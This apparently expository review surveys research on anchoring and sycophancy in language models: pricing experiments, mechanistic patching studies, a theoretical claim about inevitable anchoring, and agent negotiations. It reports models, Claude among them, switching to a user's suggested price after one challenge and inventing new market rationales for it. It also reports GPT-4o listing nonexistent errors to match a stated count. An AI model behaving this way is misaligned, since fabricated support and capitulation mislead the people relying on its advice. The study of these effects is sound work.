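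Both models gave "a previous analysis" almost as much weight as McKinsey, which is harder to justify because the phrase doesn't identify the analyst or the method. Replacing "an intern" with "a previous analysis" nearly doubles Claude's index without adding anything Claude could check.

If a model weighs evidence sensibly, it should also rely more on a suggestion when it has less information of its own. Cohen and Hage-Youssef gave the models two weaker briefs, one with ranges instead of exact figures and one without the target margin and the cost of winning a customer. They found the models' susceptibility largely unchanged, although the index rose slightly, from 0.45 to 0.49 and 0.51 for Claude and from 0.69 to 0.75 and 0.78 for GPT.

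This was a mild test, because both weaker briefs still listed the competitors' prices. Those prices may matter most to the models, since when no number was suggested, weakening the rest of the brief changed the models' average prices by at most about $2. A brief that left out the competitors would be a much better test of how a model treats a suggestion when it has little other information.

### What happens when the user questions the answer?

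Cohen and Hage-Youssef also made the suggestion after the model had recommended a price. If that price differed from the suggested one, the user asked whether the model was sure, then added "In fact" and the same sentence about the intern, McKinsey or another source. If the model still didn't adopt the suggestion, the user sent up to four more such messages. The table shows how often the models recommended exactly the suggested price.

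| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude, in the request | Claude, one challenge | Claude, up to five | GPT, in the request | GPT, one challenge | GPT, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | 3% | 84% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| $52 / $47 | 23% | 99.6% | 100% | 5% | 26% | 69% |
| $65 / $58 | 43% | 99.8% | 100% | 52% | 66% | 93% |
| $78 / $70 | 15% | 97.5% | 100% | 7% | 32% | 68% |
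| $100 / $90 | 0.1% | 64% | 99% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 11% |
| $160 | 0% | 13% | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the suggestion was one of the three middle prices, a single challenge made Claude adopt it in 97% to 100% of conversations. Claude also accepted more extreme prices, some of which were bad for the business. At $30, each shirt earns $18 over its unit cost, but winning a customer costs $25 to $40, according to the brief. The seller would lose money on every customer who buys only one shirt, yet Claude switched to $30 in 84% of conversations.

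Claude also changed its reasons. In one conversation it first recommended $48 as a competitive launch price. After the user mentioned that an intern had suggested $160, Claude recommended $160, moved the shirt into the luxury category and cited a gross margin of 92.5%. It now said $48 "risks commoditizing a genuinely differentiated product". A manager who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that the price came from an intern.

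This exchange is an extreme case, although the researchers call it representative. Only 13% of conversations about $160 ended this way after one challenge, and a first price of $48 is more than three standard deviations below Claude's average. Claude typically starts around $64 and then argues for $52 or $78.

After a challenge, the source of the suggestion hardly affected Claude's answers at the middle prices. It still mattered at $100, but the ranking of the sources had changed. Claude adopted $100 in 43% of conversations when the source was an intern and in 79% when it was another language model, although these two sources had almost the same effect when the suggestion was part of the request.

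GPT's answer was much harder to move, and the cited source still made a difference. At $70, one challenge succeeded in 67% of conversations when it cited McKinsey and in 15% when it cited the intern.

In Cohen and Hage-Youssef's results, suggesting a low price lowered GPT's price more when the suggestion was in the request than when it came afterward as a challenge. This contradicts their statement that a challenge moves both models' prices substantially more than the same suggestion made beforehand. A suggestion of $26 in the request lowered GPT's average from $56.97 to between $46.43 and $51.56, depending on the source. As a challenge, the same suggestion left the average between $56.68 and $56.91. A $10 suggestion lowered the price by about $5 in the request and had no measurable effect as a challenge.

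The same may be true at $70. If GPT kept its original price in the 68% of conversations where it didn't adopt the suggestion, the average rose by only about $4, compared with more than $11 when the suggestion was in the request. Once GPT has recommended a price, it apparently either keeps that price, as it usually does, or switches fully to the suggested one. A business that wants an independent opinion from GPT would therefore do better to ask for a price before mentioning its own figure. With Claude, this only works if nobody replies to the first answer.

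The experiment can't show how much of Claude's reversal is due to timing, because the follow-up message also expressed doubt and introduced the suggestion with "In fact", as if correcting a mistake. It also can't show what "Are you sure?" does alone, because every challenge named a price. Two more versions would help separate these effects, one with "Are you sure?" and no price, and one with the intern's price and no doubt.

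### Anchoring, deference and sycophancy

Cohen and Hage-Youssef call all these effects confirmation bias, which in psychology means favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. Claude's reversals seem more like sycophancy, a model's tendency to give answers that match a user's expectations instead of the strongest available evidence.

Sycophancy differs from anchoring and from reasonable deference in why the agent's answer moves. Suppose an agent would recommend paying a graphic designer $46.25 an hour, but recommends $49 after the client mentions $60. If a dice roll of 60 would have moved the agent just as far, the cause is anchoring. If the agent moves further for a client who has hired ten designers than for one who has hired none, it is deferring to experience, and $49 may well be the better answer. The agent is being sycophantic if it moves further because the client sounds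 annoyed, even though the evidence is the same.

These causes can operate together, and the index doesn't separate them. Testing for anchoring requires a number that gives no evidence about the right answer. A researcher can test for deference by changing how reliable the source is, and for sycophancy by changing what the user appears to want.

The suggestions in the initial T-shirt request reveal little about sycophancy, because the users never gave their own opinion and only passed on what an intern, a manager or somebody else had suggested. The pattern across sources looks mostly like deference, possibly with some anchoring. Even an intern's unexplained guess had an index of 0.30 for Claude and 0.52 for GPT, and it is hard to tell how much of that influence is justified.

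Claude's average recommended price was about $70 when the request included a suggestion of $78. When the user instead suggested $78 in a single challenge to its first answer, Claude recommended exactly $78 in 97.5% of conversations. An adviser who weighs evidence should arrive at about the same price either way, since the brief and the suggestion are the same. The user's doubt adds a little evidence, because people often question an answer for good reason, but not enough to justify a difference this large.

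A more innocent explanation than sycophancy is that a model might read "In fact, my direct manager suggested $78 to be the right price" as a polite instruction to use $78, as many employees would. Following that instruction would be reasonable, but inventing a new market analysis to support it would not be. This explanation works less well for an intern, whose suggestion nobody has to follow, and the intern's $78 still succeeded in 95% of conversations.

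Cohen and Hage-Youssef review conflicting studies on whether models give in when challenged. Some find that models trained with human feedback abandon correct answers when a user objects. Others find that models are overconfident in their first answer and resist changing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the first description and GPT-5.4 Mini is closer to the second, so a general statement about how language models respond to challenges would be wrong for one of them.

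### Does a random number have the same effect?

Jhang tested anchoring more directly by labelling the same number as random or reliable. In each of the 50 factual questions, the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so a model that repeated the anchors would have an index of 1.

The small open model Qwen3-8B came close to doing that, even though the prompt described the numbers as random. Its index was 0.946, which means its answers after the high anchor were typically about 2.15 times as large as those after the low anchor. For gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model that reasons before answering, the index was 0.039, and answers after the two anchors differed by only about 3%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also had small indices, and for Sonnet the effect was not statistically significant.

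GPT-6.1 Sol and the Gemini 3.8 Flash models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so an anchor under either label should not have changed those answers. Their results therefore don't show that the newest models have overcome anchoring. Jhang found no single pattern in how the models responded to the two labels.

Jhang found that asking for five estimates with weights instead of one number lowered Qwen3's index for random anchors from 0.946 to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss's from 0.039 to 0.197. A business that adopts this format to reduce anchoring could therefore increase it, depending on the model.

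Jhang made a similar comparison with everyday decisions, which have no answer to memorise. The model estimated the probability that one of two options was better for a person. Some prompts included a default option and an explanation that someone had chosen it at random. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended an option. Random defaults generally had small effects, while the adviser shifted the probability by more than five percentage points in all six model configurations. Models should respond more to the adviser, at least when the prompt makes the difference this clear. Real prompts seldom do, as when a spreadsheet contains a leftover price with no note that it is irrelevant.

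Jhang describes AnchorBench (Borjigin and colleagues, 2026) as a benchmark that separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and varies how they appear in the prompt. How an anchor is presented can matter as much as its value. Vaccaro's 2,430 set-ups, which produced indices from below 0 to above 1, included anchors in a comparison question, anchors embedded in the text and anchors mentioned only in passing.

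A number that the user states as a fact can have an even larger effect than McKinsey's. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. In some prompts, Yang stated that the text had "exactly" a certain number of errors, either two more or two fewer than the true number. For two GPT and two Claude models, raising the stated number by four raised the number of errors reported by 3.3 to 3.7, an index of 0.82 to 0.94. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an index of 0.90, twice its index in the T-shirt experiment.

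Some models reported false errors to match the number in the prompt. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when given no number. When told there were six, it repeated that one and added five false ones, including four nonexistent spaces. As with Claude's new arguments for a $160 T-shirt, the model started with the number and then produced support for it.

Yang uses the word anchoring only to describe the behaviour, since the experiment can't separate anchoring from imitation or from following instructions. A prompt that states an exact number of errors and asks the model to find them is also an instruction. The stated number barely changed the answers of the two Gemini models in the test, which had indices of about 0.05 and 0.04. But these models also reported too few errors whatever number the prompt stated, so their low indices may reflect a general tendency to underreport errors.

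Cohen and Hage-Youssef similarly saw little or no systematic response to the suggested prices from Gemini 3 Flash. They found its answers unreliable and dropped it from the rest of the study, so their figures describe only the two models that responded to suggestions.

### Do instructions to ignore the number help?

Lou and Sun (2026) tested whether models would still anchor on an irrelevant number in the prompt when told to ignore it or to reason step by step. According to Jhang's summary, stronger GPT models still did with either instruction. Huang and colleagues (2025), whom Jhang also cites, found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models. Both findings could hold if training a model to reason reduces anchoring more than instructing it to reason does, but this is a guess because the studies used different models and questions.

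Recent models can even overcorrect. In another experiment, Jhang revealed the ending of a short everyday story, then asked models how likely that ending had seemed beforehand and told them to set it aside. People usually give too high a probability because the ending seems obvious in hindsight. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower probabilities than they had given without knowing the ending. When Jhang removed the instruction to set it aside, Sonnet's estimates rose by about four percentage points, so the instruction had affected its answers without restoring the original ones. A pricing agent that overcorrected in the same way would set too low a price after being told to ignore a high suggestion.

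Leaving the suggested number out of the prompt is safer. A business that wants to know what a model would charge can ask in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the intern's price, then compare the two figures itself. If the number has to stay in the prompt, adding several independent figures may help, because no single one would then stand out.

Researchers know less about why some models are more susceptible than others. Yang cites work by Owusu and Feldman (2026) that links susceptibility to a model's confidence and to its post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches the model to follow requests and behave as users want. A link with confidence would make sense, because people also rely more on an anchor when their estimates are uncertain, and both models in the T-shirt experiment gave the suggestion slightly more weight when the brief was vaguer. Post-training is a plausible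 cause of sycophancy in particular, because human raters may reward a model for agreeing with them. The T-shirt experiment can't test this, since both of its models had already been post-trained. A test would need to give a base model and its post-trained version the same brief and suggestions.

### Are models easier to influence than people?

To compare models fairly with people on the same task, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, used a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets of hidden prizes and can spend points to reveal a prize before choosing. Playing well requires judging when more information is no longer worth the points. Cherep and colleagues converted the game to text and tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with about 300 to 340 trials per model for each type of nudge. A nudge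 is a change in how the options appear that leaves the player free to choose any of them.

*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) gives some of the results. The last column describes only the models whose figures stand out, and other models may have been closer to people.

| Nudge | People who followed it | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One basket is the default | 88% | 99–100% for several models |
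| Random basket suggested early | 35% | Much higher for many models |
| Random basket suggested late | 25% | 7–13% for some models |
| Poor option highlighted | 57% | 83–100% for most models |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that models are far more responsive to nudges than people. Late suggestions are an exception, since some models followed them less often than people did. This result also seems to contradict the T-shirt experiment, where a late suggestion influenced Claude the most. The difference may arise because a player who has paid to reveal several prizes has evidence that the suggested basket is a poor choice, whereas Claude had no correct T-shirt price to discover before the user objected.

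Nudges can also help. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), an earlier report on this research, describes nudges that the researchers calculated to improve human players' scores, and these improved some of the models' scores too. A model that follows every cue does well when the cues are good, so its final score is weak evidence of its judgment. Dolan reports that some models matched people's scores while searching quite differently. Some revealed nothing before choosing, and others paid to reveal whole rows.

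Cherep and colleagues found that reasoning models were sometimes, but not consistently, about as sensitive as people. According to Dolan, they estimate that the extra computation for reasoning could make an agent 30 to 100 times as expensive to run. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of how people played, didn't reliably help.

People and models did the same task, except that people saw a grid and the models read text. But the task was to choose between baskets, and none of the nudges suggested a value for a number that the player then had to estimate or set, so the results can't show whether models anchor more than people.

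The available comparisons of anchoring are much looser. Claude's index of 0.45 for the T-shirt is within the range of 0.4 to 0.5 found among people valuing houses, and GPT's 0.69 is above it. But the estate agents in Tucson saw an actual listing price, which is better evidence of value than the intern's opinion given to the models. The index also depends on how far away the anchor is. The listing prices were only about 11% from the official appraisal, while the T-shirt suggestions were 20% from the model's usual price.

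Comparing Claude with GPT is fairer, because both models received the same brief and suggestions at the same relative distances from their usual prices. The fairest comparisons are between versions of a prompt given to the same model, such as those that attribute the suggestion to an intern or to McKinsey, or those that label it random or reliable.

A proper human comparison would be easy to set up because Cohen and Hage-Youssef have published their prompts. Another team could give the same brief and the same eight suggestions to people who set prices for a living, then question their first answers in the same words. Some of them would probably give in to their manager as well, and it would be useful to know how many.

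## What happens inside a model when an anchor moves its answer?

In small open models, researchers can trace an anchor's effect from the prompt to the answer. The effect seems to depend on many connections between components rather than on a few faulty parts, and low and high anchors work largely through the same connections. The models studied this way have at most 8 billion parameters and answered mostly factual questions, and nobody has traced the effect of a suggested price through a large commercial model.

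### Copying activations from one run to another

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates these lists layer by layer (Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers). In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward block processes each token's list separately. The model computes the scores for the next token from the list at the last position, so if a client mentions $60, attention heads must copy information about that number forward before it can affect the answer. *Induction heads*, which *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes as copying from text earlier in the prompt, could plausibly do this.

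To find the components responsible, researchers use activation patching, which means overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then repeats the Colosseum run, but replaces one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark.

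For the graphic designer, the two prompts would differ only in whether the client mentions $30 or $60. Suppose the model answers $43 to the first and $49 to the second. If copying one attention head's activations from the $60 run into the $30 run raises the answer to $45, that head alone can transmit a third of the anchor's $6 effect.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that patching one place at a time misses some interactions between places. For example, if the answer rises only when two heads both carry the $60, pasting in just one of them has no effect, even though both matter.

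Patching also needs a separate run for every component, which soon becomes too expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Write *M*(*a*) for the model's output score as a function of one activation *a*, and suppose the patch changes *a* by *δ*. Then

true effect = *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*)

estimated effect = slope of *M* at *a* × *δ*

A single backward pass, also used in training, gives the slope for every component. The estimate is exact if the relation between the activation and the score is a straight line. If the score is instead the square of an activation that rises from 1 to 2, the true effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2, which is a third too low.

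Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of these errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates for the five most important heads were off by 20% of the full range of effects on a task about names, and by 53% on a task about recalling facts. Correcting for curvature reduced the first error to 4% but the second only to 49%. Attribution patching is thus safer for drawing up a shortlist than for measuring effects, especially with factual questions, which most anchoring studies use.

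### Connections or components?

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They offered nine numerical answers to each of 100 factual questions, including the correct value, a low anchor and a high anchor. For a question whose answer was 27 days, the anchors were 15 and 49. One of the anchors appeared at the start of each prompt, in an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine. A control version replaced the number with a string of Xs.

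All four models' answers moved towards the anchors on average. Owusu and colleagues express each shift as a share of the range of available answers. That range roughly spans the two anchors, so adding the upward and downward shifts gives an approximate anchoring index. Tuning raised the index from 0.25 to 0.34 for the Qwen model but hardly changed it for the Llama models, which scored only 0.08 and 0.09.

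To look inside the models, the researchers needed a single number for each prompt. They subtracted the score of the anchor's answer from the score of the correct one:

*m* = score of the correct answer − score of the anchor's answer

If *m* is 2.0 in the control version, the odds of the model answering 27 days rather than 15 are exp(2.0), or about 7 to 1. If a slot machine showing 15 lowers *m* to 0.7, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. In the base Qwen model, *m* fell by an average of 1.28 after low anchors and 2.29 after high ones.

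Owusu and colleagues then used attribution patching to rank every component, and separately every connection between two components, by its estimated influence on *m*. They kept the top-ranked ones at their control values, replaced everything else with activations from the anchored run, and measured how much of the fall disappeared:

share recovered = (*m* with the kept part − *m* anchored) / (*m* control − *m* anchored)

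If keeping 5% of the connections raises *m* from 0.7 to 1.74, the share recovered is 1.04 / 1.3 = 80%. This step uses real patching, so errors in the ranking may lead to a poor choice of connections but don't distort the measured recovery.

Averaged over sets of all sizes, from nothing to the whole model, the best method for connections scored 0.92 to 0.97 out of 1. The corresponding method for single components scored 0.60 to 0.71, and random connections scored 0.25 to 0.33. Switching off a few "biased" heads would therefore probably be a poor remedy. However, part of the difference between connections and components comes from resolution, since keeping a head means keeping all its connections, useful or not. Connections also score higher on tasks unrelated to anchors.

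Low and high anchors acted through the same layers and shared about two thirds of their top 5% of connections. The connections chosen with one anchor worked almost as well for the other. A model therefore seems to have one main route for both low and high anchors. The route differs between model families, with Llama's most influential connections starting in the earlier layers and Qwen's in the middle and later ones.

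Owusu and colleagues also conclude that tuning changes which connections matter most, but the evidence for this is thin. In the base Qwen model with low anchors, the model's top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the fall in *m*, while the tuned version's top 5% recovered only 29%. But results for such small sets are erratic. In the tuned Llama model, the set chosen for low anchors recovered 41% of the low-anchor effect, while the set chosen for high anchors recovered 81%. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), small fluctuations in importance scores can turn into large differences between the circuits that researchers find. The base and tuned versions also shared 64% to 66% of their top connections, barely less than low and high anchors shared within one model.

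### How common is the effect, and what reduces it?

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions they produced with help from DeepSeek-R1. In 60 questions, the model first classifies the answer as higher or lower than an anchor and then estimates it. The other 40 mention an irrelevant number, such as how many socks are in a drawer.

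A comparison question counts as anchored if the answers after high and low anchors differ significantly and the index exceeds 0.4, the bottom of the usual human range. A question with an irrelevant number counts if the number changes the answer significantly and by more than 20%. By these standards, 60.5% of questions were anchored for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 34.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 27.3% for GPT-4o. The share was lowest for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (25%) and Qwen3-235B (22%).

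Larger models clearly did better, but the benefit of reasoning is harder to isolate. On the comparison questions, the average index was 0.34 for GPT-4o, 0.32 for Qwen3 and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, but these models differ in many ways besides reasoning. The rule for irrelevant numbers is also too broad, because it counts changes away from the number as well as towards it.

The researchers then tried several remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of anchored questions.

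| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Add a background fact | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Ask it to rethink its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Train it further on unbiased answers | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Contrast early layers with the final one | 37.5–38.5% | 38.0–40.0% |
| Ask it to set its own criteria first | 24.7% | 40.8% |

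Asking the model to rethink its answer, probably the first thing a user would try, made the anchoring worse in both models. Some of the background facts contained numbers, which may have acted as extra anchors. For example, a question about plastic packaging included the fact that the UK has 27.8 million households.

The last remedy is to instruct the model to decide how it would judge the question without a reference value, and to allow it up to 128 tokens of reasoning before it answers. On comparison questions, this lowered the share from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. With irrelevant numbers, the share rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen. Perhaps the added reasoning made the answers more variable, and so more likely to cross the 20% threshold.

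### Is the effect shallow?

Huang and colleagues also patched the tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions they had already classed as anchored. They added noise to the important tokens, then restored one activation at a time to see which brought back the original answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers. The model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" hardly mattered. The researchers conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect that happens early.

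Ten questions are very few, and the result has a simpler possible explanation. Once attention heads have copied the anchor to later tokens, restoring it at its original position changes nothing, even if the copy still influences the answer. The early layers may only be where the number is copied from its original position. Using noise creates another problem, because a token may seem important either because its value raises the estimate or just because the sentence makes no sense without it. Swapping a low anchor for a high one would avoid this problem.

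Later layers do matter in a related conflict, where the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an experiment on this conflict. In GPT-2 small, the two answers competed little in the first five layers and a lot in the remaining seven. The attention heads that favoured the learned fact did so by lowering the score of the answer in the prompt. A training prior for wages might lower the score of a client's number in the same way, but nobody has checked.

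### How much does the anchor contribute to the answer?

*Anchors in the Machine* measures how much each part of the prompt, rather than each part of the model, contributes to the answer. It covers six small, old models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and calculates the probability they assign to every whole percentage from 0 to 100. When the models were asked what percentage of UN members are South American, Gemma-2B's average answer rose from 23.4% after an anchor of 10 to 52.1% after an anchor of 65, an index of 0.52. Phi-2's rose only from 31.5% to 33.0%. The true figure is about 6%, so both models were guessing.

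The prompt has four fields: a scene such as a spinning wheel, a comparison, the question and the anchor. The anchor's Banzhaf value is the average change it makes to an answer's log-probability, over every combination of the other fields. Here is an invented example for the answer "$60", with only two other fields.

| Other fields present | Without the anchor | With the anchor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
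| None | −6 | −4 | +2 |
| Job description | −5 | −4 | +1 |
| Question | −5 | −3 | +2 |
| Both | −4 | −3 | +1 |

The average change is 1.5, so the anchor typically multiplies the probability of "$60" by exp(1.5), or about 4.5. The three other fields give eight combinations, and some of the resulting prompts are hardly language, such as one that contains little more than "10. 10?".

The study averages these Banzhaf values over all 101 answers, then compares the averages for the high and low anchors. This comparison often does not match the model's behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor raised the average answer in all ten versions of the test but had the lower Banzhaf value in eight of them.

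Averaging over all the answers probably explains the conflict. Suppose a high anchor raises the log-probability of every answer above 50 by 1 and lowers that of every answer below 50 by 1. These changes cancel when averaged, but the model's average answer still goes up. Comparing the anchor's Banzhaf values for high and low answers would be more informative. The method would still measure only how much the anchor field contributes, without identifying the components that carry that contribution.

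### Is anchoring unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that no language model of the usual design can be free of anchoring. They start from three premises:

- Attention weights are never negative, and at least some are positive.
- Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.
- The output depends on both the content and the position of the tokens.

The anchoring theorem needs only the first two. If an anchor comes before a question, attention gives it some weight, so the activations at the question contain some information about it. Wu and colleagues infer that the answer must depend on the anchor, even when the anchor is irrelevant.

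The premises hold for standard transformers, including the Llama and Qwen models that Owusu and colleagues patched. Wu and colleagues say that models may behave differently if they use sparse attention, where a token can draw on only part of the earlier text, or a state-space design such as Mamba. Developers of the strongest commercial models seldom publish their designs, so outsiders can't confirm that the premises hold for those models.

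Even where both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a later layer can cancel the anchor's trace or the final scores may not depend on it. For example, a transformer that answers "27 days" to everything satisfies both premises, but no anchor can change its answer. The theorem also concerns mutual information, which measures how much the answer reveals about the anchor, so a shift of a hundredth of a cent would count, as would a shift away from the anchor.

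Wu and colleagues estimate the minimum influence as 32 layers × an average attention weight of 0.05 × 2 nats (a unit of information), which gives 3.2 nats. They call this an order-of-magnitude figure, but it can't be a minimum, because an answer can't carry more information about the anchor than the anchor itself contains. With two equally likely anchors, that limit is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Replacing the 2 in the formula with 0.69 still gives 1.1 nats, which is above the limit. The formula counts each layer's information as new, when all the layers may carry the same information.

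The tests used 12 models from the time of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, all now out of date. Anchors had more influence the earlier they appeared in an eight-sentence prompt. This shows that position matters, but leaves open whether the effect can reach zero. Jhang found an index of 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b with random numbers, which suggests that the effect can at least come close to zero.

Wu and colleagues also tested 289 people, who anchored more when the number came before the background information than after it. The researchers report an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but the averages and standard deviations in the paper imply an effect of nearly 0.8, above that range.

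### Copying a number or recalling different facts

Researchers can use psychological explanations of anchoring to design experiments on models, although a matching result wouldn't prove that people and models work alike. Huang and colleagues see a partial analogy with selective retrieval because the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer so early. But this early effect doesn't show that the model recalled facts that fit the anchor.

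If models do something like selective retrieval, a mention of $90 would change the model's activations as it processes the designer's description, and those changes would raise the rate. If the model merely copies the anchor, information about the number should pass directly from the anchor to the answer. Researchers could block the direct connections between the anchor and the answer and measure how much of the effect remains. Insufficient adjustment would be easier to look for in a reasoning model, whose written reasoning might start at the anchor and move away from it in steps.

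Few such experiments have involved prices or wages so far. SynAnchors includes some questions about willingness to pay, such as one about a cinema ticket with anchors of $12.13 and $21.22, but the published rates combine them with the trivia questions. The models in Owusu and colleagues' study chose a letter from a list, which avoids the problem of writing a price digit by digit.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef's T-shirt prompts would suit patching well, because a researcher can change $52 to $78 and leave the rest of the brief unchanged. The model would have to be open, since outsiders can't access the activations of Claude or GPT-5.4 Mini. Some models would also need patches at several positions because, as Zhang and Wang note of Gemma, they split a two-digit number into more than one token. The most useful comparison would be between $78 from McKinsey and $78 from a random-number generator. If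 the same connections carried both figures equally strongly to the answer, the stated source would not be affecting how the model uses the number, even though only McKinsey's figure is informative.

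## Does the opening offer decide the price that agents agree on?

When two language model agents haggle, the final price tends to follow the first offer, and a seller's agent told to open high gets a much better price. Whether the opening number itself causes this is less clear. Agents that split the difference between offers would produce a similar pattern, and the most striking correlation may be largely due to how the researchers rescaled the prices. When an experiment varied which side made the first offer, the agents divided the gains in much the same way.

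### The range in which a deal is possible

Suppose a graphic designer will accept no less than $40 an hour and a client will pay no more than $60. These limits are their reservation prices, and the range between them is the zone of possible agreement. Any rate inside it leaves both sides better off than no deal, so they are really bargaining over how to divide the $20 between their limits. The seller's share is

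share = (price − seller's limit) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

At $55 an hour, the designer gets 15 / 20 = 75% of the gain. If the client could pay at most $35, no price would be acceptable to both, and they should both walk away.

Neither side usually knows the other's limit, so an opening offer is hard to interpret. If the designer opens at $70, they could be bluffing, or they could have other clients who pay $65. A client who raises their offer after hearing $70 might be anchoring on that number, or might be reasonably inferring what the designer will accept.

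When people negotiate, the opening offer has a large effect on the final price. In *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), the psychologists Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler found that whichever side made the first offer got the better price, and that the first offer strongly predicted the final one. The advantage disappeared when the other side concentrated on the opener's alternatives or on their own target. Orr and Guthrie (2006) pooled negotiation experiments in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* and found an average correlation of about 0.5 between the opening figure and the outcome, so openings account for roughly a quarter of the variation in outcomes. In *Precise Offers Are Potent Anchors*, Mason and colleagues (2013) found that people's counteroffers stay closer to a precise opening (say $4,985) than to a round one ($5,000), partly because people take a precise figure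 as a sign that the other side is well informed.

### Openings and final prices when a model plays itself

The standard test for language models is NegotiationArena, a platform that Bianchi and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its agents split a sum of money, exchange resources, or haggle over the price of a single item. The models of the time, which are now long obsolete, showed strong anchoring and could win more often by pretending to be desperate.

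*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) repeated the haggling game with the models of late 2025. Each game gave the seller a random private cost between 20 and 40 units of an invented currency, and the buyer a random private value between 60 and 80. The seller always opened, and the two sides then talked until one accepted or they ran out of turns. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played 100 games against itself.

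The researchers used the formula above to convert every opening offer and final price into the seller's share of the zone, then compared their rank order. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the games ranked in the same order by opening offer as by final price. The correlation was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Both are far above the human average, though correlations from such different experiments aren't really comparable.

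Many of the sellers' opening offers were exactly 50, and others were also multiples of 5, even though the sellers' costs varied between 20 and 40. This resembles the clustering of portfolio percentages and essay grades. Every buyer in the experiment valued the item at 60 or more, and over the full range of costs and values, 50 is on average halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. A seller who opens at 50 has therefore typically given away half of the gain before the buyer responds. Because the seller doesn't know the buyer's value, it has a reason to start high and learn more from the buyer's response.

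If model buyers respond to precise numbers as people do, 50 is also a weak anchor because it is round, and 58.5 would be a better opening offer in both respects.

Ríos and colleagues also varied the width of the zone from 10 to 90 units. Sellers earned more than buyers in narrow zones and less in wide ones. The two sides earned equal amounts when the zone was about 50 wide for Claude and about 65 for Gemini, which means Claude's sellers earned about 25 above their cost and Gemini's about 32.5. The researchers suggest that Gemini values the item more when it is selling. A simpler possibility is that sellers aim for a familiar price or a fixed markup. Since they can't see the buyer's value, they wouldn't notice when the zone widened, and most of the extra gain would go to the buyer.

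### Does the correlation show anchoring?

Final prices can follow openings for several reasons besides anchoring bias, which Ríos and colleagues take the correlation as evidence of. The simplest is that people and models tend to split the difference. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, one agent asked around $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. If the seller had asked $95 and the buyer had still offered $55, splitting the difference would have given $75. The price rises by half of any increase in the opening, even though the buyer's opinion of the bike hasn't changed.

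This would still be an effect of the opening offer that a business would care about, but it wouldn't be a bias in judgment. The remedy would also differ, because a buyer who anchors needs a better estimate of what the bike is worth, while one who splits the difference needs to make a lower counteroffer.

The seller's opening offer also sets a ceiling on the price, because a lone buyer has no reason to pay more than the seller asked. A seller could get 55 after opening at 65, but not after opening at 50. Final prices would therefore rise somewhat with opening offers even if buyers otherwise ignored them.

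The rescaling causes a more serious problem. It was a sensible step, because a seller with a cost of 40 has to charge more than one with a cost of 20, and this alone could make high openings go with high prices. But the rescaled opening and the rescaled final price both contain the same two private values, which can create a correlation on their own, even if every game opens at 50 and ends at 45.

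| Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Opening of 50, rescaled | Final price of 45, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

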